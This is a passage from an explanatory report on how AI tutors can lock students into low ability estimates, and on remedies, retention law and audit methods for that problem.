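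A student may also pass a probe by luck, and the formula behind the simulation makes no separate allowance for guessing. On a question with four options, a student who knows nothing has a 25 per cent chance of guessing correctly. Over five such probes, the chance of failing all of them is 0.75^5, or about 24 per cent, so the student has about a 76 per cent chance of passing at least one. Each lucky pass raises the estimate, and the student then gets tasks that are too hard until the estimate falls again.

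The tutor could prevent most of this by following a passed probe with another at the same level and raising the estimate only if the student passes both. The chance of guessing both answers correctly is 1 in 16, and the chance of doing so at least once in five attempts is 0.28.

Requiring two passes in a row delays a capable student slightly. Suppose Jane can solve 80 per cent of tasks at the probe's level and the grader rejects one in ten of her right answers. She would then pass a single probe 72 per cent of the time and two in a row 52 per cent of the time. On average, she would need about 1.9 attempts at the pair, compared with 1.4 attempts at a single probe. This calculation assumes that the grader's mistakes are independent. If the grader misreads the way Jane explains things, she may fail both probes and keep failing them. A probe that asks for a number or an equation would avoid both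 lucky guesses and grading mistakes, because a typed answer is hard to guess and a program can check it by rule.

### Waiting for enough evidence

A tutor could also hold off acting on an estimate until it is reasonably certain. This weakens TREATMENT for a while and gives the student time to correct a bad start. Waiting for strong evidence before giving easier work leaves a student who needs that work struggling a little longer, but waiting for it before moving students on holds back those who are ready, which is the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

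Tschiatschek and colleagues simulated slow and fast learners studying 20 skills with a tutor set up as if everyone learned fast. When practice on a skill ended at an estimated mastery probability of 0.95, slow learners mastered only 64 per cent of the skills. Raising the threshold to 0.998 increased this to 95 per cent. But fast learners, who had already been mastering 97 per cent, then did about 175 problems instead of 121.

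De Barros, Ganimian and Venkatachalam (2021) tested something similar with real students in *Which Students Benefit from Independent Practice?*. They randomly assigned 4,461 students at private schools in seven Indian cities to two versions of a mathematics program. One version moved students on as soon as they completed a unit, and the other made them do extra practice exercises first. After six months, the extra practice had no overall effect on achievement, and the estimate was precise. The experiment tested compulsory practice rather than a certainty rule, but extra practice alone is not a good enough reason for any rule to keep students on a topic for longer.

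If the grader is faulty, more answers only increase the tutor's confidence in the wrong estimate. Waiting for more answers works best for isolated mistakes, such as a misread instruction on the first day.

### Fitting the model to the student

The threshold had to be so high because the tutor was wrong about how fast some students learned. Tschiatschek and colleagues' own model addresses that error instead, by estimating each student's speed. Compared with a tutor that used one set of parameters fitted to fast and slow learners together, it cut fast learners' practice over 20 skills from 170 problems to 120. They still mastered 97 per cent of the skills, as did the slow learners, who did slightly more practice than with the other tutor. With only one skill to learn, the model made almost no difference, because it had too little evidence about anyone's speed. It also worked fairly well for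 students of intermediate speed, who mastered 94 per cent of the skills even though it was not designed for them.

*How to Optimize Student Learning Using Student Models That Adapt Rapidly* (Eglington and Pavlik, 2023) argues that a tutor which assumes equal learning speeds will make poor decisions for most learners, even in the best case. It proposes two corrections that a tutor can make while running. The first tracks the model's consistent errors about a student and adjusts later predictions to offset them. The second adds a measure of the student's own performance to the model. Both made predictions more accurate in all six educational datasets tested. *Logistic Knowledge Tracing* (Pavlik, Eglington and Harrell-Williams, 2020) compared 12 models on six datasets and found that no model was best on all of them, so a developer has to test such corrections on the product's own students. Both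 papers used records of real students, but their results show how accurate the predictions were, not whether students learned more.

How much a tutor can gain by fitting learning speed depends on how much students differ in it. Koedinger and colleagues (2023) reported from 27 datasets that students differ a great deal in initial knowledge but very little in how fast they improve with practice. Most such data come from tutors that decided who practised what. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem by using data from Campus AI, a company platform that picks skills mostly at random. Among the platform's 7,161 students, a student at the 25th percentile of initial knowledge needed about 12 practice tasks to reach 80 per cent accuracy, and one at the 75th percentile needed about 3. Students at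 the 25th and 75th percentiles of learning speed needed about 8 and 7 tasks respectively.

But the finding may depend on which answers the researchers include. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same statistical model to 26 of the original 27 datasets, using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. The estimated spread of learning speeds typically more than doubled, while the spread of initial knowledge hardly changed. In some datasets, using only short runs of practice gave a spread of learning speeds many times the original.

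Individual starting estimates are therefore safer to use than individual learning speeds. The simulated fast learners were six times as likely as the slow ones to learn a skill from a problem, which probably exaggerates how much most students would gain from individual speeds. Unlike a starting estimate for one skill, a speed estimate also applies to every later skill, so if a tutor wrongly judges Jane to be a slow learner from her work on fractions, the mistake can affect how it teaches her algebra.

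### Grade-level work with support

A designer can also guarantee every student a share of tasks at the level of their class. This weakens TREATMENT, because a low estimate can no longer confine a student to easy material, and the student's answers to these tasks can expose an estimate that is too low. The Taipei programming course that Chung and colleagues studied had such a guarantee, and its students did well. But class-level tasks are a poor test of the estimate for a student who is several grades behind, because that student will fail nearly all of them whether the estimate is right or somewhat too low.

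The strictest guarantee is to assign only grade-level work. In the Rajasthan trial, students in the weakest quarter who were given such work finished 0.22 SD behind those whose work matched their level. *Which Students Benefit from Computer-Based Individualized Instruction?* (de Barros and Ganimian, 2023), a later version of that study, reports that the typical student used the program for only 329 minutes in nine months. That little use is a weak test of either policy, so the near-zero average difference between them doesn't prove that the choice is harmless for everyone else. *Do Students Benefit from Personalized Learning?* (de Barros, Ganimian and Muralidharan, 2024), the registration for an experiment in India, describes a plan to test a partly customised version alongside the two extremes, which would come closer to testing a guaranteed share of grade-level work.

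A tutor can respond to a low estimate by giving the student the help they need with class-level work instead of easier tasks. When a student makes a mistake in Zearn's mathematics program, for example, the program offers another example or a different way to solve the problem, according to LA School Report. If the student is still stuck after a few rounds, it alerts the teacher.

*Efficacy of Zearn Math over two years in grades 3 to 5*, by Pane, Doss and colleagues, reports the program's best test so far, a randomised trial with more than 10,000 students in 64 Texas schools. After two years, students in the Zearn schools scored 0.07 SD higher on the state test than students in the other schools, and those who had begun below proficient scored 0.10 SD higher. Either difference could be due to chance. The other schools mostly used programs that fill gaps from earlier grades first, so the trial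 gives some indication of how the two approaches compare, although the programs also differed in other ways.

Other studies have found much larger effects for Zearn. WestEd's *The Impact of Zearn Math in Virginia* (2026) reports that students who completed at least three lessons a week outperformed similar students by 0.34 SD. Pane and colleagues explain that earlier comparisons of this type probably overestimate the effect, because students who use a program regularly may be more motivated or have better-organised teachers, and matching them on test scores and background doesn't remove that difference. The Texas figures are therefore a better guide to what a school can expect.

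The Zearn results are also somewhat reassuring about weaker students, who did no worse on grade-level work with support than on the programs they would otherwise have used. This seems to conflict with the Rajasthan result. One likely reason for the difference is that Zearn returns to earlier material when a student needs it for the current lesson, whereas the grade-level version in Rajasthan never did. Guaranteeing class-level work is probably safer if the support can include material from below that level.

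Support takes time, which can leave less time for grade-level lessons. In Texas, students in the lowest quarter spent about as long on Zearn as the others but completed fewer of these lessons. Teachers in several schools doubted that Zearn suited struggling students. They also doubted that it suited English learners, because it teaches only in English. Help also makes it harder to judge what a student can do. If Jane solves an equation after two hints, it isn't clear whether she needed them, and a model that counts every hint as a failure will lower its estimate of her skill either way. The tutor should therefore give her some tasks where it offers help only when she asks.

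Some gaps are too basic for this approach. Education Week's *What's the Best Way to Address Unfinished Learning?* (2021) reports that an advocate of grade-level work made an exception for a second-grader who decodes words like a kindergartner, because that student needs intensive help with reading itself.

### Lower placements that expire

When a student does need work below the class's level, the tutor can give the placement an end date. The student then returns to class-level work unless new evidence shows that the easier work is still necessary. Usually, a low placement continues until someone notices a reason to end it. With an end date, NO SELF-CORRECTION stops holding on that date, even if the student says nothing and the teacher is busy. The tutor can get a similar but more gradual effect by giving older answers less weight.

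Zearn comes close to this by advising teachers to move every student to the start of a new unit in the program when the class begins it, even students who haven't finished the last one. A student who fell behind in fractions then begins geometry with everyone else. The teacher can still assign a single earlier lesson without changing the student's place in the program.

An expiry date can harm students who were placed correctly. A student may have to leave a useful fractions course halfway through, and the gap will return when algebra requires fractions. A short test before the expiry date would reduce this risk, but it would take some lesson time and the student might fail again. The tutor should base any renewal on new answers to class-level tasks, because the expiry date achieves nothing if the tutor reuses the estimate that led to the placement. The Texas trial tested Zearn as a whole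 with real students, but it cannot show how much the fresh starts contributed or how many teachers followed the advice.

### Fairer marks and less background information

Probes, expiry dates and guaranteed tasks all depend on accurate marks. When students in the simulation had 2 per cent of their right answers rejected instead of 5 per cent, the gap fell from 0.037 to 0.013 without any probes. Grading that tolerates dialect and second-language phrasing addresses the source of ERROR and removes the recurring error that would distort a probe's result.

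A grader told to ignore grammar and dialect may still reject correct answers. In their pilot test, Kamalov and colleagues worded this instruction in three different ways and took the majority verdict, but one model still rejected some correct second-language answers. When the grader is unsure about a rejection, the tutor could get a second opinion or ask the student to explain the answer another way, which takes a little time and money per answer. Making the grader more lenient would lead it to accept more wrong answers, and students who get credit for those may move on before they are ready. In a language course, the grader cannot ignore grammar, because grammar is often what the student is there to learn.

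Pelánek describes a feedback loop that affected real students on his working Czech platform and did not come from grading errors. Some students guessed rapidly through certain exercises, so the system estimated that those exercises took little time and gave less progress towards mastery for each one. Slower progress frustrated students, who guessed even more. For some skills, nearly half of all attempts were rapid guesses and nobody could reach mastery in a reasonable time. The developers solved the problem without probes by improving their evidence. They detected rapid guesses and made the time estimates more stable.

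A developer can also hide the student's background from the language model, so that income, disability or first language cannot lower its expectations. This works against ERROR before the student's first answer and against TREATMENT afterwards. It is easy to do but incomplete, because tutors in tests with a simulated student also responded to a name alone.

Hiding information can also make tasks less suited to the student. A model without access to a student's dyslexia diagnosis may set long passages of text, unless the tutor passes on the practical need, such as short texts or extra time, without the diagnosis. Probes work well with this approach because the stabilizer uses only how long a student's estimate has stayed below those of other students. It can therefore identify an underestimated student without data on which group that student belongs to.

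## What to keep about a student, for how long, and who may correct it

Jane returns to class-level work on the expiry date, but the tutor may still hold the estimate it used to give her easier work, the answers behind that estimate, a note about her and a label in last year's report. Any of these can bring the old judgement back. To prevent PERSISTENCE, a tutoring system has to let its judgements expire or let someone correct them, and both depend on what it has kept.

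### Five acts called forgetting

People who say that a tutor should forget may have any of five acts in mind.

| Act | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Giving old answers less weight | Recent answers count for more in the estimate | All the data |
| Resetting the estimate at a new course | The tutor starts from the value it would give a new student | The old answers, and often the old estimate in an archive |
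| Deleting raw data | The answers, drafts and conversations disappear | The estimates, notes and labels drawn from them |
| Deleting inferences | The estimates, notes and labels disappear | The raw data, from which the tutor can draw the same inferences again |
| Withholding a label from the next teacher | The teacher meets the student without it | The label and everything behind it |

The worst policy for an underestimated student is to delete her raw data and keep the tutor's inferences about her. Suppose a grader rejects Jane's correct explanation of why 3/4 is larger than 2/3, and the tutor notes that she "struggles with comparing fractions". Deleting conversations after 30 days protects what Jane wrote from a data leak, but if the company keeps the tutor's notes, nobody can reread her explanation and see that it was right.

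If the company deletes only the inferences, the tutor will probably write the same note again when it runs the same program on the same marks. The deletion helps if the company first repairs the grader and re-marks the old answers.

A company may also keep data that it counts as deleted. Outschool sells online classes, and its *Children's Personal Data Retention Policy* allows "deletion" to include anonymising or aggregating data so that they no longer identify a child. If a tutoring company did the same, it would remove a judgement from Jane's account, but her misgraded answers could still help to set the parameters it uses for later students.

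### Old mistakes and recurring ones

If each new answer reduces the weight of every earlier answer by a tenth, an answer keeps about 12 per cent of its original weight (0.9^20) after twenty more answers.

Making older answers count for less works well after a one-off mistake. Say Jane misreads the instructions on her first day and gets ten tasks wrong. She then gets 16 of 20 equally difficult tasks right. If every answer counts equally, her success rate is 16 out of 30, or 53 per cent. If older answers count for less, it is about 73 per cent, much closer to the 80 per cent she now achieves.

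Fading old marks does not correct for a grader that keeps rejecting one in ten of a student's right answers. The tutor records a long-run success rate of 72 per cent instead of 80, with or without fading, because the new marks contain the same error as the old ones. Only better marking, or someone rereading the answers, can remove that error.

Fading old answers also makes an estimate less precise. If each new answer reduces the weight of earlier ones by a tenth, the estimate fluctuates about as much as a plain average of 19 answers, even when the student has given hundreds. For a student who gets 80 per cent right, chance alone typically moves the estimate by 9 percentage points, compared with 4 for a plain average of 100 answers.

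If a tutor reduces the weight of old answers only when new ones arrive, it will never revise its estimate of a skill it has stopped testing. If it sets Jane no algebra, her poor algebra answers from last year keep their full weight. For such skills, the weight should also fall over time, so that the estimate moves back towards the starting value for a new student and the tutor has a reason to test the skill again.

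### How long a record should last

Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, has argued for learner models that last a lifetime and stay under the learner's control. She has also written with Susan Bull about open learner models, which students can inspect. *A Framework for Facilitating Self-Regulation in Responsive Open Learning Environments* (2014) cites a review that lists open and long-term modelling among the field's important advances. With a lasting record, a new program doesn't have to start from nothing, and a student can challenge its mistakes. If a new tutor puts Jane on fractions that she mastered two years ago, the old record is her best evidence that the tutor is wrong.

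Privacy advocates want companies to keep as little data as possible for as short a time as possible. The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) includes their arguments in its summary of public comments on new American rules for children's data. Mental Health America supported the changes partly because they would help stop companies from keeping profiles of children indefinitely. Consumer Reports expected them to leave less data for thieves to steal and to prevent unexpected uses such as advertising. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked for a stricter limit that would let companies keep data only as long as necessary and proportionate for the service the family had requested. EPIC's *Updated COPPA Rule (Finally) Finalized Today* (2025) ties routine data collection to commercial surveillance and profiling.

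Epic Games and a policy centre asked the Commission to let companies keep certain data indefinitely, for example so that a child would not lose scores and purchases in an online game. The Commission refused, but it allows a company to keep data for a stated period after the child last used the service.

Privacy advocates mostly worry about leaks and advertising, while supporters of lasting models worry about wasting knowledge about the student. Protection against a self-fulfilling estimate depends mainly on who would notice the mistake. A lasting record that students can inspect protects those who look at it, understand it and disagree with it. An expiry date also protects students who never look or who believe the low estimate.

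Deleting a student's stored estimates also has drawbacks, and the first is repeated testing. Under Bayesian knowledge tracing with the parameters used earlier, a student who knows a skill and makes no slips needs three problems to pass it after a reset. Resetting 40 skills that she has already mastered would therefore give her at least 120 extra problems, or two hours of work at a minute each. If the tutor had underestimated her, with a stored estimate of 0.1, she would need four right answers to pass without a reset, so the reset saves her only one problem per skill. In a tutor that marks accurately and keeps testing, the extra work outweighs this benefit. A reset is far more useful where the stored estimate decides something that her answers cannot change, such as which course she starts in.

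The second drawback of a full reset is that it erases the record of what helped, such as short texts read aloud for a dyslexic student. His parents must explain his needs again, and his first wrong answers in the new course may reflect his reading more than his mathematics. The tutor can then misjudge his mathematics, which is the kind of error the reset was meant to remove.

### Letting students see and challenge the estimate

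An open learner model is one that the student, and sometimes a teacher or parent, can view. According to *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (2018), designers have opened models to encourage students to assess themselves and reflect, and to make the models more accurate by letting students correct them.

*Towards Mining Creative Thinking Patterns from Educational Data* (2022) distinguishes four kinds by how much the student can do:

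- Inspectable: the student can see the model but can change it only by answering more questions.
- Editable: the student can change it directly.
- Co-operative: the student and the system both contribute, and the system combines their views.
- Negotiated: the student and the system discuss their differences until they agree on what to record.

Mr Collins, a language tutor from the 1990s, had one of the first negotiated learner models. It displayed its assessment of the student beside the student's own, so that the two could settle any disagreement. In some models, a student who disputes an estimate gets a question on that topic. A probe the student requests can correct a low estimate that the tutor's ordinary tasks would never have tested, and failing it should discourage her less because she chose the challenge.

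Like any probe, a challenge works only if the marking is sound, so a rule-based program or a teacher should mark the deciding question.

Letting a student edit her learner model freely avoids relying on the faulty grader, but she could claim skills she lacks or lower a correct estimate because she doubts herself. Students may not prefer free editing, either. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) mentions anecdotal evidence that students trusted a tutor with an open model more when they could not change its assessment.

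The trials so far are encouraging, but they have tested showing students a model of themselves more than letting them correct it. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* describes TARDIS, which coached young people for job interviews. It showed them charts of how it had judged their behaviour and a timeline of the signals behind each judgement, but they could not change anything. Among 28 high-risk students aged 16 to 18, the 14 who saw the model improved significantly in key behaviours compared with the 14 who did not. A trial of that size can reliably detect only very large effects, of about 1 SD, so the true effect could easily be smaller than the measured one. The result also may not carry over to mathematics, which is quite different from interview behaviour.

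*Toward Personalized XAI* cites a study closer to school work, in which Long and Aleven found that an open model had a positive effect in an algebra tutor. They designed the tutor to teach students to assess themselves, so the benefit may have come as much from that practice as from the display.

Neither trial settles whether seeing a low estimate does harm. The TARDIS result is slight evidence that it doesn't, since students who were already struggling improved after seeing a machine's criticism of them. But adults in Bauer and Gill's experiment drifted towards erroneous scores, and test labels seem to have affected whether Massachusetts students went to college. The results probably differ because TARDIS showed students behaviour they could change at the next attempt, whereas a label such as "Warning" describes the student as a whole.

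A tutor can therefore lower the risk by what it displays. "Seven of your last ten equations were right, and the three errors were in the signs" shows Jane what to work on next and gives her something specific to dispute, which "Level 2" does not. The English and Texan research on class rank gives a strong reason to leave out comparisons with other students, at least for children, although *TrueLearn* (2023), a description of software for recommending learning materials, counts such comparisons among the advantages of open models. *TrueLearn* also notes that some people understand these displays better than others. Students who understand the display and feel confident enough to argue will challenge it most readily, and an underestimated student may lack both the understanding and the confidence.

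### DeepTutor's editable memory

According to the documentation by Zhao and colleagues, as of the end of July 2026, the open-source tutor DeepTutor already lets users read and edit all three layers of its memory, which are stored as files. The first layer is a dated trace of events, such as quiz answers. The second holds facts drawn from that trace, with a separate file for each part of the program. The third combines those facts into a profile of the student and a few other summaries.

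Each statement in the third layer cites the second layer, and each statement in the second cites the first. A graph lets the user trace any claim about herself back to the events behind it. If the profile says that Jane confuses the chain rule with the product rule, she can find the answers that led to that claim and check whether she made the mistake. The system can also mark a knowledge gap as resolved, so that a past difficulty need not be mistaken for a current one.

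A correction may not last, though. If Jane deletes a sentence from her profile but leaves the facts and events beneath it, the next update could add it back. To be safe, she would have to correct every layer. The command for clearing memory has a similar problem. It can clear either everything or only the first layer, the events, which leaves the conclusions in place after their evidence is gone.

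DeepTutor's release history shows why the evidence matters. A release on 14 June 2026 rebuilt its guided lessons with a strict mastery requirement, and one on 30 June included fixes to the grading of multiple-choice questions in those lessons. Such fixes change only future marks, so a student who was misgraded earlier may still have wrong marks in the trace, and perhaps a "gap" in the profile, until someone regrades those answers. Regrading is possible for questions saved in DeepTutor's question bank, which keeps the student's answer beside the reference answer.

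All this suits an adult who runs the program on a personal computer. A ten-year-old is unlikely to check three layers of notes, so in a school a teacher or parent would have to do it, or the system would have to ask the child simple questions such as "Is this still hard for you?"

### American law on keeping and correcting

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) governs online services that collect personal information from children under 13. Companies have had to comply with most of the amended COPPA rule since 22 April 2026. Under its *Data retention and deletion requirements* (eCFR), a company may keep a child's information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purposes it was collected for, and never indefinitely. The company must publish a policy that states those purposes, the business need for keeping the information, and a timeframe for deleting it.

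The rule does not set a specific number of years for keeping data. The Federal Trade Commission accepts personalised content as a purpose if the company discloses it. A tutor could therefore probably keep a low estimate of a child's ability from age seven to twelve without breaking the rule, if the child used the tutor throughout and the published policy gave a reason.

The Commission has only partly settled whether COPPA covers inferences. A consumer group asked it to declare that anything inferred about a child is information "concerning the child", arguing that parents should be able to delete assumptions that could lead to stigma or discrimination. Companies asked for the opposite ruling. The Commission ruled only that inferences drawn from sources other than the child fall outside the law. A tutor's estimate comes from the child's own answers, which the law does cover, so a careful company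 would treat the estimate as covered too. The Commission also dropped its proposed changes for educational technology because the Department of Education was planning its own, and the Commission still applies its older guidance to schools.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) gives parents, and students once they turn 18 or enter college, rights over records held by schools that receive federal money. According to the Student Press Law Center's *FERPA*, the law covers a record if it directly relates to a student and is maintained by the school or someone acting for it. If a company runs a tutor for a school, the tutor's estimate of a student seems to meet both conditions, so parents can probably ask to see it.

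Under the eCFR's *What Are the Procedures for Amending Education Records?*, a parent may ask the school to amend anything inaccurate or misleading in a student's record. If the school refuses, the parent can have a hearing before someone with no direct interest in the outcome. A parent who loses may add a statement of disagreement. The school must keep that statement with the disputed part of the record and disclose the two together.

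But the procedure covers facts recorded wrongly, and the U.S. Department of Education excludes grades, opinions and other substantive decisions. *Education Records and FERPA* (LawHelpMN, 2026), a Minnesota legal-aid guide, lists evaluations of performance and placement decisions among the exclusions. Its example of a correctable error is an A entered as a D. If the grader accepted Jane's answer but the database stored it as wrong, her parents could have it corrected. If the grader misjudged the answer, the school could reply that this was an evaluation. An estimate of 0.17 or a note that she struggles with fractions is an evaluation almost by definition.

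FERPA therefore lets parents read a tutor's inferences but gives them little ability to change them. A school need not hold a hearing on a request that falls outside FERPA's amendment procedure, so the parent may not get to add a statement either. Parents have a stronger route in disputes about a disability. USD 443, a Kansas school district, directs them to the special-education procedures, which include mediation and formal hearings.

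Contracts can fill some of these gaps. *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) describes one such agreement from November 2026. Randi Weingarten, who leads one of the unions, hopes its safeguards will one day be "embedded in law".

### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an examination wanted to see his script. The EU's Court of Justice held that both his written answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, because personal data includes opinions and assessments. A tutor's estimate of a student is also an assessment, so European law covers inferences much more clearly than COPPA does.

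Article 16 of the GDPR lets people have inaccurate data corrected. The Court explained in *Nowak* that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. An examination records what a candidate knew on the day, so the candidate cannot use this right to change wrong answers afterwards. The candidate could use it if the examiners had mixed up two scripts, or if the comments misreported the examiner's evaluation. A mark that faithfully records a grader's poor judgement may not fit either example.

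A student has a better argument for correcting an outdated estimate. A tutor keeps the estimate to choose her current work, so an estimate that reflects only what she knew last year is arguably inaccurate for that purpose. The GDPR also requires data to be kept up to date where necessary. No court has yet applied this reasoning to a tutor.

Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased, for instance when an organisation no longer needs it, but a school can refuse if it must keep the data to meet a legal duty. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law permits such a decision under a contract or with explicit consent, the person can demand human review and contest the result. Choosing Jane's next exercise is too minor to fall under Article 22. Automatic placement in a lower course could well fall under it, unless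 a teacher really reviews the placement.

The EU's AI Act places duties on the makers and users of AI systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process", and systems that assess what level of education a person should receive. Many AI tutors evaluate learning outcomes, so their makers will have to examine training data for bias, keep logs and allow for human oversight, among other things. For systems that keep learning while in use, Article 15 also requires measures against biased outputs that feed back into later inputs, much as they do in a self-fulfilling learner model.

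An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, so schools cannot yet rely on them. They will apply to inferences by regulating how a system produces them. The Act gives a student a right to an explanation of some significant decisions, but no general right to correct an estimate. She will still need the GDPR for that.

### A schedule by type of data

The law mostly sets outer limits, and companies and schools choose the actual retention periods within them. No experiment has compared retention periods in a tutor, so the periods proposed here are judgements based on how each type of data can help or harm a student.

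| Type of data | Keep until | Who may correct it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and marks | One term after the course ends | Student, parent or teacher can ask for re-marking | Someone may need them to prove a grading error |
| Low estimates of a skill | The end of the course, with old answers fading | Student by a challenge, teacher directly | An error here hides itself |
| Evidence of mastery | Two years, with a short check before use | Teacher, after new answers | It saves repeated testing, and an error soon shows |
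| Written notes on ability | Half a term, unless new answers support them | Student, parent or teacher | A note can be vaguer than its evidence |
| Support that works | The family or school changes it, with a yearly review | Student and parent, with the school | Losing it does harm |
| Risk labels for teachers | The end of the school year | Teacher, with the student's comment attached | A new teacher should first see the student's work |

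This schedule keeps a student's answers longer than low estimates and notes, so that no low judgement remains after the answers it was based on are deleted. This conflicts with the wish to delete children's writing quickly. A company can reduce the risk of keeping old answers by storing them separately, where the tutor cannot use them for teaching and staff can open them only to settle a dispute.

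The schedule also keeps evidence of mastery longer than low estimates, because a short check will usually reveal when a student has been wrongly credited with mastery. The drawback is that students who really are behind begin each course with some work that is too hard. A brief test in the first week can limit this, and the tutor can use the record of support to decide what help to offer immediately.

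When a student or teacher raises the tutor's estimate of what the student can do, the tutor can accept the change immediately and set a harder task, since the student's answer will soon show whether the correction was right. When someone lowers the estimate, the tutor should ask for new evidence before accepting the change, because otherwise a teacher's false expectation could enter the record unchecked.

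The tutor also has to send every correction to wherever the old judgement went, including dashboards, exported reports and the memories of other programs. If it can't change a copy, it can at least notify whoever holds that copy. FERPA's statement of disagreement is a useful model because it stays with the record when the record is shared. A report that labels Jane "at risk" in mathematics could include a line giving the date of the last evidence and her reason for disputing the label.

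## How to test a tutor for self-fulfilling judgements

A parent or teacher can dispute one judgement of one student, but a fault that holds many students back slightly is hard to spot in a single student's record. Finding it requires testing the tutor as a whole. Developers usually test how well the learner model predicts students' next answers, but a tutor with self-fulfilling estimates can do well on that test.

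### Why accurate predictions are not enough

Outcomes are easier to predict when their probability is far from 50 per cent, so a tutor can look more accurate just by setting work that is too easy. If Jane has a 95 per cent chance of getting each task right and the tutor predicts exactly that, its average squared error is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. If her chance is 75 per cent and the tutor again predicts it exactly, the error is about 0.19.

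The tutor also chooses the questions, which determines what answers are available for testing its predictions. In *Exploring the Role of Small Differences in Predictive Accuracy using Simulated Data*, Nižnan, Papoušek and Pelánek simulated 5,000 students who each answered 50 questions from a pool of 200 covering two separate skills. One learner model assigned every question to the right skill, while a faulty one assigned 50 to the wrong skill. When other models chose the questions, the correct model predicted students' answers better than the faulty one. When the faulty model chose them, the two did almost equally well, because the answers it collected gave little evidence of its mistake. Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar problem in lending, where a bank has repayment data only on the loans it approved.

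A good tutor can also score badly on prediction accuracy. When a model with perfect knowledge of the students chose the questions, every model made larger errors, and even one that predicted the same chance of success for everyone did about as well as the rest. Students' answers to well-chosen questions are hard to predict, so a company that improves its tutor should expect its accuracy scores to fall.

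Accuracy is still useful if the data come from a source other than the tutor being tested. When the simulated students answered every question in random order, a significantly more accurate model also assigned more questions to the right skill.

As in the radiotherapy example, a model can keep predicting well while its use harms people. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which everyone used to get the same treatment and a model now decides who keeps it. Suppose a school used to give all students class-level work, and 80 per cent of the stronger half and 50 per cent of the weaker half passed the course. The school then gives the weaker half easier work, and their pass rate drops to 35 per cent. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks students who pass above those who fail, rises from 0.66 to 0.73 because the weaker students now fail more predictably, even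 though neither half does better than before.

In this case a rise in AUC is a sign of harm, and a fall would mean the easier work had helped. If the school had previously given everyone easy work, the reverse would be true. An AUC score therefore means little unless the evaluator knows what work students received before.

Comparing predicted pass rates with actual ones is more informative. The original model predicted that 50 per cent of the weaker half would pass, so a result of 35 per cent is a warning. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities match the results both before and after a school or hospital starts using it, decisions based on it have changed nobody's chances. A company should therefore keep the predictions it made before the tutor was introduced. If the company retrains the model on the new results, the model will predict 35 per cent and the warning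 will disappear. But pass rates can also change because of a new examination or a new teacher, so van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomised trial.

### Randomising the starting estimate

The counterfactual definition of a self-fulfilling judgement leads to the strongest test, which gives similar students different estimates and compares what they learn:

1. The tutor calculates its usual starting estimate for each new student, with a margin of error.
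2. A random half of the students start at that estimate, and the other half start at a higher value within the margin.
3. The tutor teaches both groups and updates its estimates as usual.
4. Researchers record the gap between the groups' average estimates after 10, 20, 50 and 100 tasks.
5. At the end of term, everyone takes the same test, which the tutor neither sets nor marks.

| | Both groups score the same | The higher start leads to higher scores |
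|---|---|---|
| Estimates converge | The tutor corrects a low start in time | The tutor corrects it, but students have already lost learning |
| Estimates stay apart | Lock-in without a measurable loss of learning | Lock-in with a loss of learning |

If the students with the higher start score lower, the harder work harmed them and the usual estimate was safer.

Two groups can also converge on the same wrong estimate. A grader that keeps rejecting right answers would affect both groups equally, so the tutor would still pass this test. The test also covers only errors no larger than the safe range allows, so it provides little evidence about a student whom the tutor places three years too low.

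For a tutor that keeps written notes, researchers can instead choose a random half of returning students at the start of term and hide the notes on their ability from the tutor, while leaving the notes on support needs in place. If those students get harder work and learn more than the rest, the notes on ability were holding the rest back.

The Tennessee experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues shows that schools can randomise a task rule among thousands of students. But the experiment lasted one class period, and detecting lock-in would take at least a term.

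### Setting a few tasks at random

A tutor can set some tasks without using its estimate. It picks these reference tasks at random from the material the class is studying, whereas it sets a probe just above the estimate. Reference tasks show what students can do, including on work the tutor would never otherwise have set them.

Papoušek, Stanislav and Pelánek, in *Evaluation of an Adaptive Practice System for Learning Geography Facts*, used this method on a working website. On each map, every tenth question, starting with the first, asked about a randomly chosen place and gave no answer options. The first of these came before the adaptive program could influence the student's practice on that map. The other questions came from one of four versions of the program, ranging from fully adaptive to fully random, and the site assigned new learners to a version at random. In about two months it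 collected more than 1.3 million answers from roughly 20,000 learners.

For a school tutor, the auditor would compare groups of students with the same estimate from the tutor. If students who speak English as a second language do better than the others on the reference tasks, the tutor is underestimating them. A rule-based program should mark these tasks, because a biased grader would hide the difference. The answers also provide the randomly collected data needed to compare learner models fairly.

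Reference tasks are better for judging groups than individuals. A student who does 200 tasks in a term would get 20 reference tasks. If she gets 60 per cent of those right, chance typically moves her score by 11 percentage points. For a group of 100 similar students, chance typically moves the average by about 1 point.

Random tasks will sometimes be too hard or too easy, which may put some students off. In the geography trial, 15.1 per cent of learners using the fully adaptive version came back after a break of at least ten hours, compared with 13.1 per cent using the fully random one. Making only one task in ten random should have a smaller effect. Learners who leave also distort the results, because those who remain may be the ones the tutor suits. An auditor should therefore report how many students in each group stopped using the tutor and when.

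### Using an outside examination

An auditor can check the tutor's estimates against a state test or school examination without changing the tutor. As with reference tasks, the auditor compares students with the same estimate. If one group regularly scores higher in the examination, the tutor underestimates that group, which is evidence for ERROR.

This check can fail when the self-fulfilling effect is strongest. If a year of easy work has brought Jane down to the level the tutor estimated, her examination result will match the estimate. An examination a few weeks after she starts is more likely to reveal the error. If the difference between the estimate and her results disappears by summer, the auditor has to find out whether the tutor corrected the estimate by raising it or her results fell behind those of similar students.

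Papoušek and colleagues note that outside results are usually unavailable for open websites, whose users may never take a relevant examination. Schools already hold test scores for most of their students.

### Comparing students near a threshold

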